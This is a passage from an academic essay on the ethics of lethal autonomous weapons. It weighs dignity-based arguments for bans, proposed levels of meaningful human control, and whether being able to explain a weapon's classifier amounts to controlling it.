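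The argument about objects most directly supports the no-people rule, because the objection is that a sensor profile represents a person as a set of features. The ICRC has proposed such a ban. The rule would forbid anti-personnel mines, which most states have already renounced by treaty. It would also forbid letting a sentry gun, such as Samsung's SGR-A1 on the southern side of the Korean demilitarised zone, fire at people without a human's approval.

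A weapon that attacks whatever matches the profile of a tank also kills the crew, though the profile contains nothing about people. One could argue that correctly describing a driver's tank doesn't treat him as an object, or that the attackers have ignored him altogether, which is hardly more respectful. The arguments about judgement and mercy apply to him just as they do to an infantryman. Amoroso and Tamburrini put "humanly inhabited" targets in the same class as human ones, which seems the more consistent position for anyone who starts from dignity. This would greatly widen the no-people rule, which would then forbid anti-tank mines and any Harpy aimed at a radar with its operators inside.

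The table applies the rules as first stated, without an exemption for attacks on missiles or an extension to crews.

| Weapon | Individual-target rule | Bounded-attack rule | No-people rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Forbids | Forbids, unless the mine soon disarms itself | Forbids |
| Anti-tank mine | Forbids | Forbids, unless the mine soon disarms itself | Permits |
| Harpy hunting for radars | Forbids | Permits over a small area for a short time | Permits |
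| Phalanx firing at missiles by itself | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Sentry gun firing at people by itself | Forbids | Permits within a marked strip and for limited hours | Forbids |
| Shell or missile fired at a map reference | Permits | Permits | Permits |

### Mines, shells and missiles

All three rules permit ordinary artillery, yet shells kill people whom nobody has individually chosen. A gun crew fires at a crossroads because enemy columns use it, killing whoever is there. Either this violates their dignity too, or the shell differs from the autonomous weapon in some relevant way. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Robert Sparrow's article of the same name, Jenkins and Purves argue that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory".

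In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) compares autonomous weapons with cruise missiles and mines. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away almost certainly doesn't know whom he will kill. When a soldier lays a mine, who it will kill hasn't even been determined. If an attacker can respect his victims in these cases, then an autonomous weapon can't be disrespectful just because the attacker doesn't know who the victims will be, or because that hasn't yet been determined.

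One response is to condemn the older weapons as well. Sparrow observes that many people already feel uneasy about mines and anonymous killing at long range, so the comparison may count against those weapons instead of in favour of robots. But people may dislike mines mainly because mines kill children years after a war. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow's reply to his critics, mentions a case without this danger, in which an army lays mines around a fixed installation, marks the area and fences civilians out. These mines seem much less objectionable, perhaps partly because an enemy soldier knows where they are and can stay away. The sentry killed by the loitering munition had no such warning, but a soldier killed by a shell has none either, so the lack of warning can't distinguish autonomous weapons from artillery.

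Dignity might require that a human make the last selection of what to strike, but it is unclear why leaving that selection to a weapon should make things worse for the people who die. A gun crew choose a place, and the shell hits that place or misses it. A loitering munition makes a further selection after the last human decision, because it passes over some objects and strikes others. Some long-range missiles already fall between the two. Sparrow said in an interview with Ethics & International Affairs that cruise missiles have a limited capacity to determine which of a list of targets they will strike. A shell that hits a crossroads kills everybody there, including an ambulance driver, whereas a weapon that selects might leave the ambulance alone. And if it is disrespectful to use a weapon that registers only a person's rifle and uniform, it is hard to see why using a weapon that registers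 nothing shows more respect.

Sparrow's own argument, that there may be no person on the attacking side, works only if the robot itself does the killing. He means weapons so complex that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. Wind may carry a shell to the wrong place, but the shell does not select its target. Sparrow adds that the more supporters of these weapons praise their capacity for complex decisions, the harder it becomes to describe them as mere tools. But he concedes that the argument weakens if we regard the weapon as a tool, and that some of the weapons now in development will probably have no agency. The Harpy surely belongs in this group.

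For such weapons, Sparrow relies on convention. He argues that what counts as disrespect for an enemy, like what counts as mutilating a corpse, depends partly on shared understandings that change over time. He thinks most people already understand sending a robot to kill someone as treating that person "like vermin". Some object that a Hellfire missile kills in the same way whether it comes from a helicopter or a robot. Sparrow replies that the officer who sends the robot is using the robot as a weapon, rather than launching a Hellfire, so the robot has to be compatible with respect.

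This position is coherent, but it makes the wrong depend on attitudes that might change. If people came to regard autonomous weapons as they now regard artillery, using them would no longer express contempt, and this part of the objection would no longer apply. Sparrow accepts that his case is weaker than other critics would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty. He also says that if the campaign for a ban succeeds, we will understand it to have recognised something that was already true. It isn't clear how this fits with the role he gives convention, unless the convention already exists and the treaty only records it.

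Weapons also differ in how much time passes between the decision to attack and the death. This difference is less dramatic, but it doesn't depend on convention or on whether machines are agents. A shell lands within a minute or two of the order, a cruise missile may fly for an hour, and a mine may lie in the ground for decades. The longer the gap, the less likely the reasons for the attack are to still hold when somebody dies. By this measure, an autonomous weapon that searches for ten minutes is closer to a shell than to a mine. The difference is one of degree and matters only to the judgement argument, but it explains why the bounded-attack rule treats old and new weapons more consistently than the other two rules do. A defender of the individual-target rule or the no-people rule needs a further reason to forbid a machine that selects its targets while permitting a shell that can't.

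### If the machine kills fewer civilians

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that autonomous weapons could eventually behave better than human soldiers. As Sparrow reports his argument, a designer can make a robot take more risks with its own safety to be sure of its target. The robot will also have better sensors, combine information faster, and never shoot out of fear or anger. Arkin judges these weapons against how soldiers actually behave, and he cites the attitudes and conduct of American troops in Iraq to show how often soldiers fall short of the rules.

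Sparrow replies that this is the wrong standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. People can always refrain from attacking civilians, so it is reasonable to demand that they do, even if they seldom manage it. In Sparrow's view, only someone who cares solely about the number of deaths could justify sending a machine that will foreseeably break the rules.

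This seems right as a reply to the negligent soldier, but a commander choosing between two ways of carrying out an attack isn't making an excuse. If infantry would kill three civilians and the machine would kill two, the commander who sends the infantry exposes someone to an avoidable danger. That person can complain of a lack of respect as well as a bad result. Jenkins and Purves similarly argue that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and autonomous weapons would cause fewer civilian casualties, then sending the weapons is consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect.

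Some supporters of robotic weapons also appeal to what civilians want. Brian Williams, whom Sparrow cites, argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the far more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow answers that an attacker who offers people a choice between his robots and his soldiers is close to coercing them, so their preference can't justify the attack. He is right, but someone with no good options may still have a strong claim to the less dangerous one.

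Kahn (2022), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect for Human Dignity*, holds that an action in a just war shows basic respect for human dignity if and only if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, doesn't target non-combatants, and keeps incidental harm to them to a minimum. He concludes that an autonomous weapon shows basic respect if and only if it is "functionally isomorphic" to a responsible combatant, meaning that it does what such a combatant would do in the same circumstances, whatever goes on inside it.

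He supports this with three cases about an officer called Gamma, who needs to capture a position in a just war:

- In Case 1, the only available soldiers would probably attack civilians, while a futuristic autonomous weapon would distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks that Gamma may use the weapon.
- In Case 2, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians. Kahn thinks that Gamma must now use the weapon.
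- In Case 3, disciplined soldiers are available too, but the weapon is even more accurate than they are. Kahn thinks that Gamma must still use it, unless something else counts against it.

Kahn is willing to grant that using the weapon expresses contempt for the enemy soldiers. He observes that few of us would mind a robot clearing rats out of a derelict building, but many of us balk when its targets are people. But he thinks some violations of dignity are much worse than others. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity because they badly damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. He says that failing to protect civilians as well as one could is probably a violation of this kind, while expressing contempt for combatants probably isn't. His Priority Hypothesis is that someone who can prevent a violation of basic dignity must do so, even if that means committing a lesser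 violation, which implies that Gamma should send the machine.

A defender of human decision can reply that this ranking deals with only one of the dignity arguments. If the judgement argument is sound, killing the enemy soldiers is itself unjustified, rather than justified but insulting, and it damages their ability to live self-directed lives as badly as anything can. Gamma would then face violations of basic dignity on both sides. Kahn could answer that the enemy soldiers were lawful targets, but on the judgement argument that isn't enough to justify killing them.

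A responsible combatant sometimes holds his fire even though all four of Kahn's conditions allow him to shoot, as Stigler did with the damaged bomber. If the standard of the responsible combatant includes such restraint, a machine has to do much more than discriminate accurately to meet it. If it doesn't, the four conditions leave out part of what responsible combatants do.

Gamma's choice is also unusually narrow. Kahn deliberately leaves out weapons under meaningful human control, so Gamma can send soldiers or an unsupervised machine, but not a machine whose targets a person approves from a safe distance. Most of the advantages Arkin lists come from better sensors, faster computing and the absence of a frightened soldier on the spot. An army could keep many of these advantages with a human approving each attack, though it would act more slowly and need a radio link that the enemy might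 jam. The lives-saved argument therefore supports removing the human only where delay or a lost link would lead to civilian deaths, or where the human would cause more mistakes than they prevented.

No machine like Gamma's was available when Kahn wrote. He acknowledged in July 2022 that there were few if any contexts in which autonomous weapons would consistently discriminate better than well-trained and conscientious soldiers. How many people die also depends on how often armies attack. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, recalls that Norbert Wiener and Günther Anders feared in the mid-twentieth century that replacing human labour with technology would lead to more violence. If machines killed half as many civilians per attack but made armies attack three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half. So respect for civilians favours a machine that would reduce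 the number killed, but a commander can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it would, and he may still owe something to the soldiers it attacks.

### Resting a ban on dignity

Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons because they endanger civilians would have a weaker case if the weapons became accurate. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), therefore advise them to put dignity first. The two German scholars support a ban, and they agree that current machines can't reliably tell civilians from combatants. They also understand that campaigners emphasise this because it has worked before. The campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines described mines as weapons that can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and campaigners later won a ban on cluster munitions by comparing unexploded bomblets to mines.

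Rosert and Sauer think this approach has two faults when applied to autonomous weapons. Better technology might make the argument obsolete, and until then it draws campaigners into hypothetical disputes about what machines will be able to do. The approach also implies that autonomous weapons may kill soldiers as long as civilians are safe, although soldiers have dignity too. Rosert and Sauer fear that states would then only restrict the weapons, allowing them in marked "kill boxes" or on the high seas, where few civilians are present. Sparrow's analysis suggests that this fear is reasonable. He finds that machines might reliably distinguish military from civilian objects in submarine warfare, air combat and attacks on tanks, where the targets have crews.

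Their minimum requirement is that humans always make the life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. The bounded-attack rule does not meet this requirement, and neither does the no-people rule unless it covers crews. The requirement is closest to the individual-target rule, limited to attacks that would kill someone.

They answer the objection that dignity is too vague for a treaty by noting that the law of war already relies on vague concepts, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. This is a fair reply, though courts and armies have spent decades working out what those concepts require in particular cases. They also reject the objection that death is the same whoever causes it, arguing that the difference matters to the victim and even more to the society that does the killing. A country whose soldiers never bear responsibility for a death may lose touch with humanitarian norms.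 This argument about society no longer concerns the victim's dignity, but it would hold even if the arguments about the victim failed.

Rosert and Sauer also recommend dignity because most people react to these weapons viscerally, and an appeal to dignity suits that reaction. That may be good advice for a campaign, but it isn't a reason to think the dignity argument is correct. Technical progress can't refute the argument, but a run of terrible accidents can't confirm it either, so it offers little to a government that doubts the philosophy. And if a machine as good as Gamma's were built, supporters of a ban based on dignity would have to defend the ban to the civilians the machine might have saved. Rosert and Sauer don't want campaigners to give up the argument about civilians altogether, and say they favour using any valid argument.

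### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one rule. Their *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) begins with what the human is supposed to achieve, and gives the human three roles. The human must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction doesn't end in an attack on civilians. The human must also keep accountability possible, so that a court can hold somebody responsible for a crime, and make sure that a moral agent, not an artificial one, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They later called someone in this last role a "moral agency enactor". They base the role on dignity, because an attack by a machine rules out in advance any appeal to the humanity that the victims share with the people on the other side.

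They then distinguish five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets within a mission that humans defined at the start, with no further human involvement.

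Levels 1 and 2 apply by default. A state may use less control only if other states have agreed to an exception, in the form of an if-then rule about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 is enough for Iron Dome or the German MANTIS system when they shoot down incoming rockets and shells. Level 3 may be enough if planners have already chosen the target, since the human then only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. Weapons that loiter, learn or swarm need more control because they are harder to predict. Level 5, which corresponds to the bounded-attack rule, doesn't count as meaningful control.

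This model sensibly doesn't require a sailor to approve every shot at a missile. It also requires states to argue openly for each exception instead of relying on a general assurance that humans are in control. But the three roles don't always require the same thing, and dignity supports less of the model than it might appear to. For the Korean sentry gun, Amoroso and Tamburrini demand at least level 3 even where no civilians are present, because the fail-safe role requires a human to check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. If the gun could recognise surrender perfectly and a named officer answered for every shot, only the dignity role would still require a human, and their case for level 3 would depend entirely on the arguments about judgement and mercy.

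Their wording also shows how hard it is to draw the line in the right place. The 2019 report accepts level 4 for weapons that defend sites or vehicles with people in them, which could include a gun that shoots people as they approach a base. They later narrowed the exception to defences against objects. This fits the role of protecting dignity better, because the person in front of the gun cares whether it fires at people, not whether its owners are defending themselves. Including property is stranger, because if a machine offended against dignity by deciding to destroy an empty truck, it is unclear why destroying a rocket would be any different.

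A person at level 3 could approve each target in a second without thinking about it, and would then be a moral agency enactor in name only. To prevent this, Amoroso and Tamburrini also set conditions on training and design. Operators must learn where the system is likely to fail. Designers must give them understandable information about the machine's processing and an explanation of why it recommends or is set to carry out a particular attack. In 2019 they thought engineers still struggled to provide enough of either for weapons that use machine learning.

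## Whether being able to explain a system amounts to controlling it

Amoroso and Tamburrini ask designers for explanations, but they also want a human with the power to approve or stop an attack. Being able to explain a weapon seems to be neither sufficient nor necessary for controlling it. An operator could accurately say what a weapon targets, why it selected a particular vehicle and when it is likely to make mistakes, yet have no power to approve or stop the attack. The claim that explanation is necessary is closer to the truth, because commanders need to know what a weapon will do, even if they don't need to know why.

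### Who thinks explanation is enough

Governments that publish principles for military AI nearly always include something about explanation. The Pentagon's 2020 list requires AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO adopted a similar list in 2021, with explainability and traceability as a joint item. Britain's 2022 list includes "understanding", which means the people who work with a system must have an adequate grasp of it and its outputs. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that such policies, including those of Australia and South Korea, generally call for systems that are ethical, equitable, traceable, explainable and governable.

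None of these lists equates explaining a system with controlling it. The Pentagon and NATO put the ability to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off under governability, and Britain puts human control under responsibility. The Pentagon's rules for weapons don't equate the two either. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) lists seven requirements from the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy. One is an interface that trained operators can understand. The others are built-in safeties, realistic testing, time limits, protection against tampering, training, and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the 2023 version required room for human judgement, proof of the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, and consistency with the AI principles. The presidential memorandum of June 2026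 that ordered a review of the directive calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026).

Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, probably comes closest to claiming that being able to explain a system amounts to controlling it. The paper appeared while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding work on AI that explains its decisions. Salmanowitz argues that operators could test a weapon in simulations, read its explanations and then decide which tasks to give it. If it later attacked civilians, responsibility would lead back to whoever made that decision. People supervising a weapon in action could also spot early mistakes in how it analyzes a target. In both cases, though, the explanation helps because somebody can act on it, by withholding a task or stopping an attack.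 Salmanowitz doesn't claim otherwise, and says explainable AI won't make these weapons lawful by itself or improve their ability to tell civilians from combatants.

She also suggests that programmers could let a weapon fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria. This would be real control, but it would come from the rule that blocks the shot, since the explanation alone would only describe the shot.

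Liu and Xu (2025) take a similar position on AI in general. In *Human-controllable AI*, they call the ability to interpret a system the basis of control, but also require that people have effective ways to intervene.

The claim that being able to explain a system is alone enough to control it has no obvious defender, but it is worth testing because an army could still act on it. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, worries that explainability will become a formality, and that armies will then deploy systems that nobody on the spot can predict or handle responsibly.

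### What control requires besides explanation

Like Roff and Moyes, the American defence analysts Horowitz and Scharre don't count pressing a button on cue as meaningful control. Their example is a person in a room who fires a weapon whenever a light comes on. To exclude such cases, they propose that control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
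2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

An explanation of the weapon's behaviour supplies only part of the knowledge in the second component, since the operator also needs to know who is standing near the target and what the attack is meant to achieve. It doesn't supply the third component at all. If the person in the room had a screen showing accurate explanations of why each light came on, but still had to press the button every time, they would be better informed but have no more control than before.

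Horowitz and Scharre based their components on weapons that armed forces already use. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely on sensors and computers, and some of the missiles can't be recalled. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot still has control, because trained users understand how the missile works and where it fails, and so can use it appropriately. By contrast, the campaign group ICRAC said in 2014 that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre object that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that no one can stop a stone after throwing it.

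This is a good objection to ICRAC's wording, but we can't use a definition that must fit every uncontroversial weapon to judge whether we should have accepted those weapons. Horowitz and Scharre give a practical reason for the constraint, which is that states won't adopt a definition that outlaws much of what they own. They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new requirement or only a way of ensuring that armies obey existing law. Someone who believes that dignity requires more than the law does could accept all three components and still think them inadequate.

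The Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a more ambitious theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may know they ought to help a stranger in trouble outside, yet be unable to leave the house. They understand the situation, but what they do doesn't respond to that understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and set two necessary conditions for controlling it.

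The tracking condition says that the whole system, people and machines together, must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A pair of conditionals from the philosopher Robert Nozick is used to explain this. Suppose a commander relies on a system to tell whether children are present at a target. If children were there, the system would have to indicate that they were, and if they weren't, it would have to not indicate them. The weapon's behaviour must change accordingly. The system doesn't have to be perfectly reliable, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

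Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Someone could explain this program completely and correctly, and it would still fail the tracking condition. So being able to explain a system doesn't establish that it meets the condition, although the explanation may be how someone discovers that it doesn't.

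The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Philosophers use "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. A commander may likewise be responsible for what a weapon does hours after launch.

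Explanation helps more with tracing than with tracking, because tracing requires understanding. But the same person has to both understand the system and feel responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody does both. The programmers know a weapon's limits very well, but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. The weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though between them they know everything they need to know about it and nobody intends to misuse it.

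The two conditions can apply to a whole organisation, so some of the control may lie with the people who plan the mission and choose the weapon. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that following NATO's targeting procedures would be enough, even with no operator present at the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control doesn't have to be close in time or place, but they doubt that a procedure guarantees it. Before launching, a general would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law in the area where it will be used, whether anyone could deactivate it at once and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. A general could be ordered to assess all this without being able to do it.

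This theory depends heavily on which moral reasons count as "relevant". A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon to massacre civilians satisfies both conditions, because the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands it and is clearly culpable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result, and say that control doesn't make an attack right. They also acknowledge that people who agree on the tracking condition may disagree about whether a given weapon meets it, because they disagree about which reasons count. The theory can't settle whether reasons for showing mercy to a lawful target count, but if they do, as they did for Orwell, a weapon that perfectly separates soldiers from civilians still fails the tracking condition.

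### Understanding without control

Someone can explain a weapon without being able to control it. An enemy intelligence officer might capture a loitering munition, take it apart and learn to predict and explain everything it does, but he would still have no control over the next one that flew over his trenches. An engineer on the attacking side who can watch the munition's sensor data but cannot send it commands has no control over it either. She might see it turn towards a school bus and know exactly which features of the bus had misled it, but she could not stop it.

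A defender of the claim could say that these people aren't operators. An operator who understands the weapon before launch can choose where to send it, or not send it at all. Horowitz and Scharre have this kind of understanding in mind when they count missiles as controlled even though they can't be recalled, and it does make a difference. But this operator has a choice as well as understanding. If a superior has already fixed the area and the time and ordered the launch, the operator can foresee the same mistakes but do little to prevent them, short of disobeying.

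The choice to launch or not may also be too crude, because it lets the user control whether an attack takes place but not which vehicles the weapon destroys. How much control this gives depends on how much the weapon might do after launch that the user would not have wanted, and that depends on where it is used as well as on the weapon itself.

### One classifier in two areas

Consider an invented weapon that hunts armoured vehicles. Its classifier, the part of the software that sorts objects into types, detects 95% of the armoured vehicles it passes over and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones. The weapon attacks whatever the classifier flags. If there are *A* armoured and *C* civilian vehicles, we should expect 0.95*A* correct selections and 0.02*C* wrong ones, so the expected number of wrong selections as a share of the expected total is

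0.02*C* / (0.95*A* + 0.02*C*).

A commander could send it to a wide area with a lot of ordinary traffic, or to a smaller one that scouts have surveyed.

| | Wide area | Surveyed area |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles | 20 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 200 | 5 |
| Expected correct selections | 19 | 9.5 |
| Expected wrong selections | 4 | 0.1 |
| Wrong selections as a share of the total | 17% | about 1% |
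| Chance of at least one wrong selection | 98% | about 10% |

The last row assumes that mistakes about different vehicles are independent. But a classifier that mistakes one farm truck for a tank will probably mistake similar trucks too, so errors may cluster.

Suppose the weapon destroys a farm truck, and the engineers establish that it misclassified the truck because a long irrigation pipe on the roof looked like a gun barrel and the engine was hot. That explanation would be equally true in either area, and the operator could understand it equally well. But in the wide area the commander should have expected to hit about four civilian vehicles, and in the surveyed area probably none. The software is identical in both cases, so the difference in control comes from the commander's choice of where to use it.

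Explanations could still help in the wide area, but only if somebody used them to change something. Engineers who learned about the pipes might retrain the classifier and halve its rate of false alarms, or a supervisor who saw the reason for each selection might catch half of the mistakes in time. Either would reduce the expected number of wrong selections from four to two, which is still almost 10% of the total. To do as well as the survey did, the supervisor would have to catch 95% of the mistakes without rejecting any genuine target.

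Limiting the area also protects people when the commander's understanding is wrong. Suppose the 2% figure came from tests without farm trucks, and the true rate here is 10%. In the wide area the weapon would select about 20 civilian vehicles and 19 armoured ones, so more than half of its selections would be wrong. In the surveyed area about 5% would be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars. If a car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers can improve the car, but a city can also bring it under control by giving it a separate lane.

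The survey helps only while it is accurate. If 60 more civilian vehicles drove into the small area while the weapon was searching, the expected share of wrong selections would rise from 1% to 12%, even though the commander would understand the classifier just as well as before.

### Controlling a weapon nobody can explain

In the surveyed area, the commander needed to know the weapon's error rates, its range and how long it would search, but not how the classifier worked. If the area had no civilian vehicles, the commander wouldn't even need to know the rate of false alarms to keep them safe. So a person can limit a weapon without being able to explain its inner workings.

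Wood points out that most autonomous weapons in use contain little or no AI, and argues that their users don't need to be able to explain how they work. A soldier who knows when a radar-hunting missile will work and when it won't can use it responsibly without being an engineer. Wood accepts that knowing why a weapon behaves as it does may help soldiers learn the rules for using it, but says that during an attack they need it to be predictable.

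For systems that do have complicated AI, he says, explanations mainly benefit the people who design and repair them, as we saw with the irrigation pipe. In an older assessment quoted in the catalogue We Count, FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, also found explanation techniques useful primarily for identifying bugs and called for more research on whether they help users.

Wood argues that if nobody is supervising the weapon, nobody can read an explanation during the attack. Before launch, the weapon could only list the many things that might influence it, such as light, temperature and the angle of approach, and the list would be too long to use or too short to be reliable. An explanation might help a supervisor, but it can also mislead. In an example Wood takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a program produced coloured maps of the parts of a photograph that had influenced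 it. The map of the evidence for a husky looked almost the same as the map of the evidence for a flute. A supervisor in combat may also have no time for an explanation detailed enough to reveal a mistake.

Wood's alternative is to treat the human as a handler, like the handler of a military dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but someone who has trained with one for years can tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood says he can distinguish six ways his own dog, Buddy, sniffs, including one for when Buddy thinks there might be food and another for when he knows there is some and is looking for it. Telling a stranger that the second is faster and more frantic wouldn't help much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs. An animal psychologist might explain dogs better than their handlers do and still be worse at predicting a particular dog.

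Wood fears that explanations could lead armies to neglect this sort of familiarity, by making it seem that anyone with general training can supervise any system. He cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In his account, engineers could have made the ship's combat system explainable, but this wouldn't have prevented the disaster, which was caused by overconfidence, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units.

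The analogy with dogs persuasively suggests that people can control a system without being able to explain it, but it makes opaque weapons look easier to manage than they may be. A handler works near the dog and can call it back. A dog also behaves much the same from one day to the next, whereas a software update can change a weapon's behavior overnight, and an operator's experience of the old version may then mislead him. Dogs make mistakes individually, but a thousand munitions with the same classifier may all mistake the same farm truck for a tank. Horowitz and Scharre also worry that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets before anyone intervened. Wood suspects that explanations make supervisors overconfident, but experiments are needed to test this.

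Hepworth and colleagues compare an autonomous system to a subordinate. They argue that "control" implies micromanagement, and that armies should aim for meaningful human command instead. Under mission command, which Western armies practise, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and lets them work out how. Commanders don't inspect every lieutenant's reasoning, but they trust a lieutenant partly because the lieutenant understands the purpose of the order and can answer for a bad decision. A munition can do neither. The comparison shows that commanders can direct something without seeing its inner workings, but not that a machine deserves as much latitude as a lieutenant.

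Other writers think opacity rules out control. Liu and Xu say that people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI system makes decisions. Nick Carroll, in the Australian military publication The Forge, contrasts two kinds of black box. People trust the flight recorder in an aircraft without knowing how it works, because they know that it will store the data. With an opaque AI system, they may not know what it will do. The argument might go as follows:

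1. To control a weapon, its user must be able to predict what it will do in the circumstances it may meet.
2. Training and testing can't cover all of those circumstances.
3. For circumstances that nobody has tested, only an understanding of how the weapon works would support a prediction.
4. Nobody has that understanding of an opaque learning system.
5. So nobody can control such a weapon.

The wolf program is a good reason to take this seriously. It scored well in tests on ordinary photographs, so someone who looked only at its scores would have expected it to recognise a husky in the snow.

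Wood replies to a version of the argument by Blanchard and Taddeo, who think machine learning makes weapons inherently unpredictable. Nobody can say in advance exactly what a drone mapping a network of tunnels will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same would be true of a soldier or a simple machine that follows fixed rules. According to Wood, we should ask whether we can predict what the drone will do *given* what it finds.

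That clears up one confusion, but it doesn't answer premise 3, which is about those conditional predictions. There are better replies to premises 1 and 3. Premise 1 is too strong, since a user may be able to control a weapon by limiting the harm it could do, without predicting each action. If the surveyed area contained only five civilian vehicles and the weapon attacked only vehicles, it couldn't hit more than five civilian vehicles there, however strangely the classifier behaved. Premise 3 doesn't account for restricting the weapon to circumstances that testers have covered. They might have tried the classifier on thousands of vehicles in the same desert at the same time of year, and the commander could forbid the weapon's use anywhere else.

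Both replies depend on the limits holding. They work well in a desert or at sea but badly in a city, where there are more people to harm and more things that testers haven't anticipated. The argument therefore seems to show only that nobody can control an opaque weapon in a crowded and changing place. Explanations wouldn't necessarily make the weapon controllable there either, because knowing that it confuses pipes with gun barrels doesn't stop people from carrying pipes in the street.

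A commander who can't explain a weapon therefore depends heavily on its testers. In a June 2026 letter to the US defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if revisions to its directive shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. A press release from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego says the president had ordered the revision partly to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Cutting back on tests could weaken control more than leaving out an explanation screen, because without good tests the commander wouldn't know the 95% or the 2%.

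### Causes, justifications and blame

Suppose now that the weapon has killed somebody and the engineers have worked out why. Does their account satisfy any claim about dignity?

Someone who asks why the truck driver died may want a cause or a justification. He died because a pipe on his roof resembled a gun barrel, but carrying a pipe doesn't justify killing anyone. Wood warns that soldiers who see a system perform well may start to treat its explanations as something like justifications for its choice of targets. This confusion is easiest when the system is right. The loitering munition struck the sentry because it detected a rifle and a certain uniform, which also help to show that he was a lawful target. But these features help justify the strike only because the law makes combatants lawful targets and a person wrote the profile with that in mind. If the profile had described farm trucks,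 the munition would have acted on that too.

The argument about judgement requires somebody to consider the reasons for a killing before it happens. A later account can be evidence that somebody did so, but it can't replace the deliberation. If a judge tossed a coin to decide a sentence and then wrote an excellent opinion defending the result, the prisoner would still have a complaint. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that people who knowingly settle an important matter with a coin must accept that others will hold them accountable for the result. This seems right, but the judge could be accountable for the sentence without having had a reason for choosing it.

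Explaining the system doesn't answer the argument about mercy either, because the explanation comes after the person who could have been spared is dead. It may even strengthen the argument about objects. An accurate account of the sentry's death would be a list of the features that matched, and critics say the weapon treats people as exactly that.

An explanation might satisfy a different claim, made on behalf of the living. The truck driver's family may want to know why he died, who sent the weapon and whether anyone could have prevented his death. Refusing to tell them could disrespect them, whatever we think about his own dignity. The engineers' report would answer part of this, but the family would probably care more about why the commander chose that road. Armies could owe a family the same account after an ordinary air strike, so this claim is not an objection specific to autonomous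 weapons.

Explanation after the fact is more useful for accountability. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did. Horowitz and Scharre describe how one might arise when a weapon that normally operates lawfully malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People designed, built and launched the weapon, but nobody chose that target, so perhaps nobody is responsible for the strike. Opacity makes the problem worse because, as the Canadian policy paper *Through a Glass, Darkly* notes, it can be difficult to trace how an opaque system reached a decision.

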